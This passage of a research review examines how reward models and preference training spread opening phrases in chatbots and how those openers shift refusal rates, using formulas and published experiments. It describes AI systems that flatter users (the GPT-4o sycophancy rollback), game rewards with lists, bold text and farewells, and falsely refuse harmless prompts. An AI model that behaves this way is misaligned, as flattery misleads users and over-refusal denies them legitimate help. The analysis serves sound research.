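Some preferences are present before a reward model sees any comparisons. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same preference data with the same settings. The Llama-based model again leaned towards words like "freedom" and the Gemma-based model towards words like "love". The probabilities that the two original language models gave to these words already showed the same difference.

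The gap narrowed early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training.

These experiments tested one-word answers about values, so they don't show that a reward model inherits a bias toward "Sure" from a language model in the same way. That is plausible, though, because developers often build reward models from chatbots that already begin many answers with such words. Researchers could measure how much of any extra reward for these openers comes from the starting model by training two reward models on identical data, one built from a chatbot that often begins answers with "Sure" and one from a chatbot that rarely does.

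## How a small reward becomes a habit of the trained model

A reward bonus for an opener affects users only if training changes how often the policy writes that opener. How much it changes depends on the size of the bonus, how heavily developers penalise drift from the starting model, and how often that model already used the opener. An opener can also become more common without a bonus, because it appears in answers that score well for other reasons.

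### From a bonus to a share of answers

Write β for the price of drifting from the starting model π₀, which Zhang and colleagues' training objective calls η. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that exactly one policy maximises this objective:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Now take an answer y and the same answer with an opener o in front. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z:

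π(o + y | x) / π(y | x) = [π₀(o + y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · exp(b / β),

where b is the opener bonus. Suppose that b is the same for every answer, and that answers with and without the opener are otherwise equal in reward. The odds of the opener then change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(b / β).

If the starting model uses "Sure," in 20% of its answers, the odds are 0.25, or one answer with the word for every four without it. With β = 0.3, a bonus of 0.30 multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), which raises them to 0.68 and the share to about 40%. With β = 0.1, the same bonus multiplies the odds by e³ (about 20), and the share rises to about 83%.

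The table repeats the calculation for other starting shares. Its last column uses a penalty of 0.48 points, the average that Wang and colleagues measured for affirmative openings in Skywork-V2-8B.

| Starting share | Bonus 0.30, β = 0.3 | Bonus 0.30, β = 0.1 | Penalty 0.48, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 17% |

A policy trained on a reward model like Skywork-V2-8B should therefore use such openers less often than before. The table also shows why a bonus matters most for phrases the policy already writes fairly often.

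Only the ratio b/β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to an average across prompts can give the wrong result. Suppose the starting model opens with "Sure," in 40% of answers to half the prompts and never in answers to the other half. Its overall share is 20%, as before. At β = 0.1, the share rises to 93% on the first half and stays at zero on the second, so the overall share is about 47%, not the 83% the formula gives when every prompt starts at 20%.

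The calculation also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. Real training can stop early and leave the share lower, or overshoot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark an answer only as valid or invalid. In its analysis, when the network can't represent the ideal policy and β is small, training tends towards policies that produce a narrow set of valid answers, even though the ideal policy would keep the starting model's variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the drift penalty only counteracts a pressure towards uniformity, and that developers have to tune it carefully. If "Sure" and "Certainly" earned the same bonus, the formula would preserve the ratio between them, but in practice one might displace the other.

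### Spreading without a bonus

Answers with and without an opener are rarely equal in other respects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula that allows for this. It concerns agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers with the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the rest. The ideal policy changes the share by

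p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here. The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. In the first example above, the formula gives a rise of 0.20, from 20% to 40%.

When the drift penalty is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the feature spreads if answers with it get a higher average reward than answers without it. Under stronger optimisation, the highest rewards count for more, so a few very high-scoring answers can make the feature spread despite a lower average reward, or become rarer despite a higher one.

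Neither version of the condition requires the reward model to reward the feature itself. The invented reward model from earlier scores complying answers 3 points above the rest, whatever their opening. Suppose the 100 answers in that example came from the starting model and all answered one prompt. At β = 0.3, the ideal policy almost always complies. Of the 65 complying answers, 45 begin with "Sure", so the share of answers that begin with "Sure" rises from 50% to 69%, even though the opener bonus is zero.

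Counting openers only among complying answers shows whether training rewards the opening word itself or just compliance. In this example, 69% of complying answers begin with the word both before and after training. A bonus for the word itself would raise that share.

The same paper traces the reward gap back to people's preferences through a statistic on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, take the probability q that people prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. The statistic is the average:

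B(x) = average of ln(q / (1 − q)).

If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences exactly and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward precisely when B is positive. If the fit is imperfect, B must exceed a margin that grows with the error.

B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose people compare ten agreeing answers with one correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 55% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 5% of the time. The first nine contribute 0.20 each and the tenth contributes −2.94, so B, the average, is about −0.11. The learned reward would then favour correction on average.

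To test the theory, the researchers took factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write n answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-n selection). As n grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

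For openers, a mixed pair would contain one answer that begins agreeably and one that doesn't. The condition would then correctly predict whether "Sure" becomes more common, but it wouldn't explain why, since the two kinds of answer could also differ in compliance, length and tone. The figure of 30% to 40% doesn't apply to openers because it measures how often reward models favour false agreement. When a model is sure of a fact, p is close to zero, so the factor p(1 − p) allows little increase in false agreement. Knowing the facts doesn't limit openers in this way.

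### Lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues traced two formatting cues from preference data to trained policies. For each cue, they removed every example containing it from the preference data, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the cue and the other answer was a copy without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred a list to the same answer without one.

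| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The first 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the effect. For bold text, adding 0.70% biased data raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. But the remaining data contained no examples of the cue, so nothing in it contradicted the added pairs. In ordinary data, where lists appear in both preferred and rejected answers, a hundred biased pairs would probably matter less.

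Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy's weights, but it still exploited a reward model's bias towards bold text and lists. As n increased, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. A rough calculation suggests a similar effect for an opener. If "Sure," adds 0.30 points, 20% of answers open with it, and other differences in score are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, choosing the best of 16 answers raises its share to about 26%.

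Training the policy had larger effects. Zhang and colleagues used the doubly biased reward model to train a version of Llama 3 that had already been trained on example answers but not on preferences.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

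Offline DPO trains on answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO collects new answers from the current policy in each of three rounds, and PPO also trains on the current policy's answers. When a cue becomes more common in one round, the reward model can therefore reward it more often in the next.

The planted pairs may not explain the whole increase. Zhang and colleagues report that lists appeared in 48.7% and 57.4% of answers from two other teams' policies, which started from the same model and used reward models trained on more preference data. In a separate experiment with another starting model, even training with the reward model without planted pairs made both lists and bold text more common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing examples of a cue from the preference data doesn't fully solve the problem. But the reward model without planted pairs was almost neutral towards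 lists in direct tests, so lists may have spread because they accompany better answers, as "Sure" does in the invented example.

The results also show that real training can fall far short of the ideal policy. With PPO's starting β of 0.01, the odds formula would predict that the share of lists rises from 27% to 98% if lists earned just 0.05 points, but it reached 46.9% after one pass through the data. Some prompts leave no room for a list, and one pass may be too little training.

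Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately introduce a preference for affirmative openings, but a policy could presumably exploit such a preference at least as easily as a preference for lists.

### Farewells that earned hearts

A stock phrase spread in a model trained at Meta, although it came at the end of a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user will react to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji. They used a million messages from Meta AI, of which 100,000 had received a heart.

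Users often gave hearts as a friendly way to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and many of the trained reward model's highest-scoring answers were farewells. A conversation that ends warmly has probably gone well, so "bye" was a sign of satisfaction but not necessarily a cause of it.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 policy, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a different weight on the predicted hearts for each. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

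| Weight on predicted hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Change in hearts received | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | 1.28 |

The version with the highest weight sometimes produced farewells turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. One user's greeting got a high-scoring reply that it had been nice chatting, with wishes for a wonderful day. Answers from both versions trained on hearts also ended with about half as many follow-up questions. Answer length barely changed, so longer text does not explain the farewells.

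The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the experiment is good evidence that this reward made "bye" more common. The odds of the word roughly quadrupled at the highest weight, but it still appeared in fewer than 3% of answers, partly because it was rare to begin with. The experiment can't settle whether the word itself raised the reward, because Han and colleagues didn't add or remove "bye" while keeping the rest of the message fixed, and the policy's tone also became more cheerful. The reward may have been higher for warm endings in general, with "bye" as the usual way to write one.

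The experiment also shows that when a developer adds up weighted scores from several reward models, the bonus for a phrase is the weighted sum of its bonuses under each model. A small weight on a reward that favours the phrase can therefore be harmless while another reward penalises the phrase.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI gave a similar explanation for a failure in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had introduced an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together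 weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The withdrawal shows that the update as a whole was responsible, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers, but it doesn't show which part of the update was. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward, like the one Han and colleagues made for hearts. The account is therefore credible but incomplete evidence that a reward can make a model more agreeable, and it doesn't cover opening words such as "Sure" or "Certainly".

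Tests before the release had not prevented the sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. A company that doesn't count compliant-sounding opening words could miss a change in them just as easily.

In its system prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the instructions placed before every conversation, Anthropic told the model to avoid "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!" and "Sure!", and in particular never to begin a response with "Certainly" (Anthropic, *System prompts*). The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the instruction that August and read it as a sign of annoying behaviour that Anthropic was trying to correct.

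That reading is reasonable, since a company has little reason to forbid a word that its model rarely uses. But the instruction isn't evidence of where the habit came from. Anthropic would have had the same reason to write it whether the habit came from a reward for the word, a reward for compliance or imitation of example answers. The same prompt told Claude not to begin with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" when it declined a task. A general reward for sounding willing couldn't easily explain both habits.

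Later prompts target other phrases. Another prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 leaves out the line about "Certainly" and forbids "I aim to be direct" and similar caveats. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* quotes an instruction for Claude Sonnet 4 not to begin by calling a question good, great or fascinating, and suggests that such lines are temporary fixes that later training makes unnecessary. The practice continues. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports an instruction telling Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

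Anthropic doesn't apply these prompts when other companies' software uses Claude directly, so researchers could measure the trained habit without the instruction, then add the instruction and see how much the habit changes. This would show how strong the habit is, but not where it came from.

### Copying as a rival explanation

Before preference training, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. OpenAI says that people or existing models write these answers. If many of the examples begin with "Certainly", the new model will learn to begin that way even if no reward model favours the word.

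Copying and reward can also work together. Supervised training sets the starting share in the odds formula, and preference training multiplies the odds.

To separate the two, a researcher can give the same prompts to the model as it stood before supervised training, after it, and after preference training, and count the openers each time. The sampling settings should stay the same. The researcher should report the share among all answers and the share among complying answers:

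- If the model copied the opener, both shares jump after supervised training and then stay level.
- If a reward for compliance spreads the opener, preference training raises the share among all answers but not the share among complying ones.
- If the opener itself earns a reward, preference training raises both.

With one answer to each of 500 prompts, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a rise to 40% would clearly exceed sampling error. The last pattern still isn't proof, because the opener could accompany some other rewarded quality, such as friendliness. The researcher would also need to measure the opener bonus with minimal pairs. A stronger test would be to repeat preference training from the same starting point, changing only the reward for the opener.

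Most existing comparisons skip the middle stage. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares how two versions of Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 scientific abstracts. One version had no instruction or preference training, and the other had both. The second version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often, but either kind of training could have caused the increase. Juzek and Ward also had GPT-4o delete comments such as "Certainly, here is …" from the text, which removed the phrases that a study of openers would count.

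A second experiment by Juzek and Ward comes closer to measuring the effect of preferences. They paired abstracts of similar length and content that contained many or few of the words the trained model favoured. Participants preferred the versions with more of these words, but only by 52.4% to 47.6%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a difference of about 0.10 points. At β = 0.1, a bonus of this size would multiply the odds by 2.6. A preference too slight for people to notice could therefore become a visible habit, though it would not explain an 84-fold increase. The experiment also compared whole abstracts, so the effect of any one word is probably smaller.

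Post-training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.49 em dashes per thousand words in text from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in text from the chat version. The paper credits RLHF, but this comparison also can't separate the effects of supervised and preference training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of another overused turn of phrase, acknowledges that attributing the habit to RLHF is only an inference without a comparison of models before and after RLHF.

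*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF. Empty rhetoric increased by about 9.4% on one benchmark and 6.1% on another. Empty rhetoric covers much more than opening words, so the result doesn't show whether "Certainly" became more common.

The most detailed account of a verbal habit in a deployed model concerns the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, a training reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task. The answers could also differ in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playful writing more generally.

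The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As the words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples of the words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

Counting openers at each training stage is harder to interpret when an earlier model wrote the examples used in supervised training. If "Certainly" first appears in the new model after that stage, the new model learned it by copying the examples, but a reward may have made the word common in the earlier model. Researchers would then have to count openers at each of the earlier model's training stages too.

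## How opening words affect what is refused

A language model generates each token of an answer based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. An answer that begins "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, because refusals usually follow those words in training text. If a reward model changes how often a policy opens with an apology or with "Sure", it may also change which requests the policy refuses. There is good evidence for parts of this chain, but nobody appears to have tested the whole chain.

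### How an opener commits the rest of the answer

The probability of an answer is the product of two others:

P(opener and rest | prompt) = P(opener | prompt) × P(rest | prompt, opener).

A policy's refusal rate therefore depends on how often it uses each opener and on how often it refuses after using it:

refusal rate = sum over openers o of [share of answers beginning with o × refusal rate among those answers].

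Suppose a policy begins 4% of its answers to harmless questions with an apology. It refuses in 89% of those answers and in 2% of the others, so its false refusal rate is about 5.5%. If training raises the share of apologies to 10% and changes nothing else, the false refusal rate rises to about 10.7%.

The 89% figure comes from an experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. The researchers supplied the first words of an answer and let Olmo-3-7B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as a chatbot, write the rest. Without a supplied opener, it refused 5.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When the answer had to start with "I'm sorry", it refused 89.1% of them, sometimes including a question about how to stop a Python program. On the unsafe prompts, the apology raised refusals from 56.3% to 99.4%. Agreeable openers reduced refusals of unsafe prompts but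 had little effect on harmless ones, which the model rarely refused anyway. Two Qwen base models behaved similarly.

The researchers chose the opener, so it must have caused the difference. The cause is less clear when a model writes its own opener, because a model that is likely to refuse is also likely to open with an apology. The 89.1% figure may be slightly too high because the grader saw the apology.

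An opener's effect depends more on what followed it in the training data than on its dictionary meaning. The same researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training data, where "okay" often introduced careful reasoning. After retraining, the model solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems when its answers had to start with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text. The effect also depends on where the word appears. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it later lowered accuracy to 30% or less.

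Researchers have found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) says this is because a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue refusing without further training.

Reinforcement learning can also work largely by changing how a model's answers begin. When the researchers trained Olmo and a Qwen model to solve maths problems, the models' predictions changed most at the first two tokens. The probability of an opening that leads to careful reasoning rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in the Qwen model. The untrained Olmo model did about as well as the trained one when it continued the trained model's openings. The experiment rewarded correct answers, so it doesn't show that reward models score particular openings higher.

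Many current models write a chain of reasoning before the visible answer, which weakens the role of the answer's opening words. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four such models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generating five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers from the same chain were much more likely to match in whether they refused than answers from different chains, so the reasoning strongly influenced the decision. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete. A "Sure" at the start of the visible answer would then mostly reflect a decision already made.

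The first words of the reasoning can still affect whether a model refuses. On prompts that one smaller model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, its first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome, and sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. A reward model that scores only the visible answer doesn't score the reasoning directly, but training could favour reasoning that leads to high-scoring opening words in the answer.

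### A bonus that changes sign with the prompt

A reward model could favour "Sure" when a user asks for a recipe and "I'm sorry" when the question is about weapons. Preference data could teach it both, because the better answer usually complies with an ordinary request and declines a harmful one, often with an apology. The model could then favour the wrong opening when a harmless request looks harmful or a harmful one looks ordinary.

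The closest test of whether an apology earns an answer a better rating used language models as judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, collected 4,606 chatbot answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other sensitive subjects. They added an apology to the start of each answer and asked 11 judges whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie, because the rest of the answer was unchanged.

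Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the version with the apology. The table shows the net win rate (the percentage of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the percentage it lost) for some of them.

| Judge | Net win rate of the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 |
| GPT-4o | +83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 |
| Command R Plus | −2 |
| Command R | −49 |

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different chatbots and only one chatbot's answers had the apology. Win rates then changed by at most 15 percentage points. Ending with a friendly offer of further help had little effect on most judges in either test, so they weren't simply rewarding politeness.

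GPT-4 Turbo also strongly preferred affirmative openings in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the same judge apparently favoured "Sure" in one setting and "I'm sorry" in the other. The prompts may not be the only reason for the difference, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked specifically about safety. Their sample apology also included a claim that the chatbot could not respond, which makes it closer to a false refusal statement than to a bare "I'm sorry". Nobody seems to have repeated the test on reward models.

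Two example requests show how such a bonus could cause both kinds of error. One user asks for a glowing restaurant review written as if by a customer. The request looks ordinary, but the better answer declines because the review would be fake. Another user asks how to kill a Python process, which sounds alarming but is harmless.

Suppose the reward model scores the right body higher than the wrong one, by 0.3 points for the review and 0.4 for the Python question. It also adds 0.6 points for "Sure." on the review request, which looks ordinary, and 0.8 points for "I'm sorry." on the Python question, which looks risky. The table shows how training changes the share of each combination of opener and body, calculated with the formula for the ideal policy at β = 0.3. All the scores and starting shares are invented.

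| Request | Opener | Body | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake review | "Sure." | Complies | 1.3 | 19% | 37% |
| Fake review | "Sure." | Declines | 1.6 | 1% | 5% |
| Fake review | "I'm sorry." | Complies | 0.7 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Fake review | "I'm sorry." | Declines | 1.0 | 79% | 57% |
| Python process | "Sure." | Complies | 1.0 | 89% | 65% |
| Python process | "Sure." | Declines | 0.6 | 1% | 0.2% |
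| Python process | "I'm sorry." | Complies | 1.8 | 1% | 10% |
| Python process | "I'm sorry." | Declines | 1.4 | 9% | 25% |

Before training, the policy writes the fake review 20% of the time. Training would cut this to about 8% without the opener bonus, but raises it to about 38% with the bonus. False refusals of the Python question start at 10% and would fall to about 3% without the bonus, but rise to about 25% with it.

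For either request, this reward model scores the right body higher whichever opener comes first, so comparing bodies with the same opener would not reveal a problem. The harm comes from which openers and bodies the policy usually writes together. For the first request, "Sure." followed by a polite refusal would score highest, but the policy almost never writes that, so the bonus for "Sure." goes mostly to answers that comply.

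Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that chatbots often announce a refusal and then help, or promise help and then refuse. They therefore classified 3,200 answers from 16 recent models by what each answer did, not what it announced. If a policy produced such mismatched answers more readily, a reward bonus for compliant-sounding opening words would do less to distort its decisions to help or refuse, though many answers would read oddly.

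The same model can refuse harmless prompts and give unsafe answers to harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). With only 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. This pattern is compatible with a reward bonus for compliant-sounding openers that sometimes becomes a penalty, but poor recognition of harmful requests would also produce it.

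In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a model begins "Certainly!" and then gives reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. A single answer doesn't show whether the opener led the model to comply or whether the model would have complied without it.

### Refusals without a refusal statement

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the openers in a model's training examples and measured the effect on false refusals. They divided a typical refusal into a refusal statement and a rationale. The refusal statement is the stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request." The rationale explains the problem, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties.

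The researchers trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They first had a larger Llama model rewrite the refusals into a standard form, with one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. Most of the original refusals already had this structure. The larger model then produced versions with the statement in the middle, at the end or alone, and a version with only the rationale. The requests stayed the same, and the wording changed as little as possible.

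The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each trained model answered properly. Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and evasive answers as refusals, and their automatic grader's judgments closely matched those of human graders.

| Model | Statement first | Statement in the middle | Statement last | Statement alone | Rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
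| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

For Llama, moving the same refusal statement from the beginning to the end raised compliance from 0.39 to 0.60, and removing it raised compliance to 0.71. In one example, a Llama model trained with the statement at the beginning refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on rationales alone gave instructions. Moving the statement helped less on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound risky, with gains of 0.04 to 0.13.

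Models trained on rationales alone were only slightly less safe than those trained on statements followed by rationales. On one set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 2% after either kind of training. On another, its compliance rose from 2% with both parts to 6% with rationales alone. The largest increase for any model was from 0% to 6%, for Mistral. On four further benchmarks, which include prompts designed to get around safety training, the Llama and Mistral models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both parts.

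Longer training answers don't explain the difference. Kim and Kim also trained models on only the first sentence of each rationale, which made the answers about as long as the refusal statements. These models still answered many more harmless prompts than those trained on refusal statements alone. Naming the requested action in the rationale helped further. Llama's compliance on XSTest was 0.80 with these rationales and 0.66 with generic ones, although naming the action also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests.

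When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the rationales in the safety examples, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 0.71 to 0.44. The phrase is friendly and contains no refusal, but Llama apparently learned to associate it with refusal because a refusal always followed it in those examples. Replacing the fixed refusal statement with 15 varied ones raised compliance from 0.39 to 0.55, so repetition explains part of the effect.

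Kim and Kim suggest that a stock opener encourages a model to react to individual words such as "kill" or "shoot". To test this, they added the refusal statement only to training answers about requests containing one chosen word, then tested the model on 50 harmless prompts for each of five words. When they chose "shoot", compliance on harmless prompts containing it fell from 0.88 to 0.72, but it stayed at 0.88 or above when they chose another word. The result for "money" is less convincing because compliance fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when they chose that word, but also to 0.42 when they chose any of the others, so part of the effect must spread beyond the chosen word.

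The difference also appeared without any training. Kim and Kim showed the base Llama model five example conversations, two of them about safety, and then asked it the XSTest questions. It answered 81% of them properly when the safety examples contained only rationales and 52% when they also contained refusal statements.

These experiments show that the opening words in training examples can change which requests a model refuses. But they used supervised training, with no reward model to score the openers. The openers they tested were apologies and a thank-you, so they don't show what effect "Sure" would have.

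### What users and reward models prefer

In reward training, the pressure towards or away from refusal begins with people's judgements. In a study for *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot. Every request looked neutral, such as one for some classic jokes, and came with a motive for the participant to imagine. The benign motive was to use the jokes in a coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to turn them into something offensive.

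GPT-4o had written five kinds of answer in advance. A direct refusal gives no reason, an explained refusal gives one, and a redirection declines but offers something related. Partial compliance gives general information without useful specifics, and without any statement that something has been left out. Full compliance answers the request. The table shows the average ratings for full compliance on a seven-point scale, then how much the ratings for each of the other four kinds differ from them.

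| Answer | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 |
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 |

Participants preferred full compliance whatever the motive, and rated it the most ethically appropriate response. The motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour compliance even when the user has said the purpose is harmful. But the participants were playing a role and the requests were mild, so people might judge a real and dangerous request differently.

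The researchers recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse, but its advantage was smaller when the motive was malicious. Partial compliance lowered helpfulness ratings by 0.76 points when the motive was benign and by about 2.1 points when it was malicious.

Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then scored the five kinds of answer. For requests that were harmless in themselves, most scorers ranked full and partial compliance highest, but they ranked direct and explained refusals highest when the prompt included a malicious motive. Unlike the participants' preferences, most of the reward models' rankings depended on the motive. The reward models differed more on requests that sounded harmful. Two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others placed it lower. Participants preferred partial compliance to the other forms of refusal, but the reward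 models often ranked it lowest.

This reversal is the best evidence that a reward model's preference can change direction with the prompt, but it concerns the whole answer. The study's example of full compliance begins "Sure!" and its example of direct refusal begins "I can't", but the rest of the text differs too. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid formulaic openings, and the answers it wrote may not have followed the examples. The users' ratings and the reward models' scores therefore can't show how much the opener contributed. Removing any openers and scoring the answers again would be an easy way to test this.

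### From an opener bonus to a refusal

A reward model can make opening words affect what a model refuses only if it scores responses differently with and without those words. Wang and colleagues found that one leading reward model does, but that it penalises affirmative openings. We still lack a comparable measurement for apologies on risky-looking prompts, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested only judges, not reward models. Even if reward models favour apologies on those prompts, the preference may not extend reliably to new ones, because Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models tend to memorise refusals as exceptions.

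The policy must then change its opening words in response to the reward. Researchers have seen lists, bold text and the word "bye" become more common under a reward that favoured them, and it is reasonable to expect the same of "Sure" or "I'm sorry". Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this.

Finally, the new openers must change whether the model refuses. The evidence for this is strong when researchers supply the opener to a base model, and Kim and Kim's results make it plausible when a model learns the opener from examples. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive the strongest training signal under supervised training, RLHF and DPO, which gives some reason to expect similar results from reward training. But this argument concerns where training influences a policy most, and it doesn't establish that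 rewarding an apology would increase false refusals.

The effect of a penalty is even harder to predict. A policy that loses points for "Sure" can start directly with the recipe instead of refusing. Without a supplied opener, Olmo refused few harmless requests, so dropping "Sure" from ordinary answers would probably harm users very little. A bonus for apologies is the more serious risk, because an apology seldom leads to a helpful answer.

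One experiment could test the whole chain. Researchers would train four copies of the same policy with the same reward model, removing the opener before scoring so that the reward model scores only the body. One copy would get no bonus for its opener. The other three would get the same small fixed bonus, one for agreeable openers, one for apologetic openers, and one for a neutral opener such as "For reference,". If refusals changed only in the copies with agreeable or apologetic bonuses, the bonus must have caused the change. The bonus should be about as large as the ones researchers measure in real reward models, since a much larger one would only show that training works.

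*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* is a suitable starting point. On harmless prompts, it averages a Skywork-V2 reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether the answer refuses. GPT-5-mini's instructions define refusals partly by phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", so it, like the reward model, should be given the answer without its opener.

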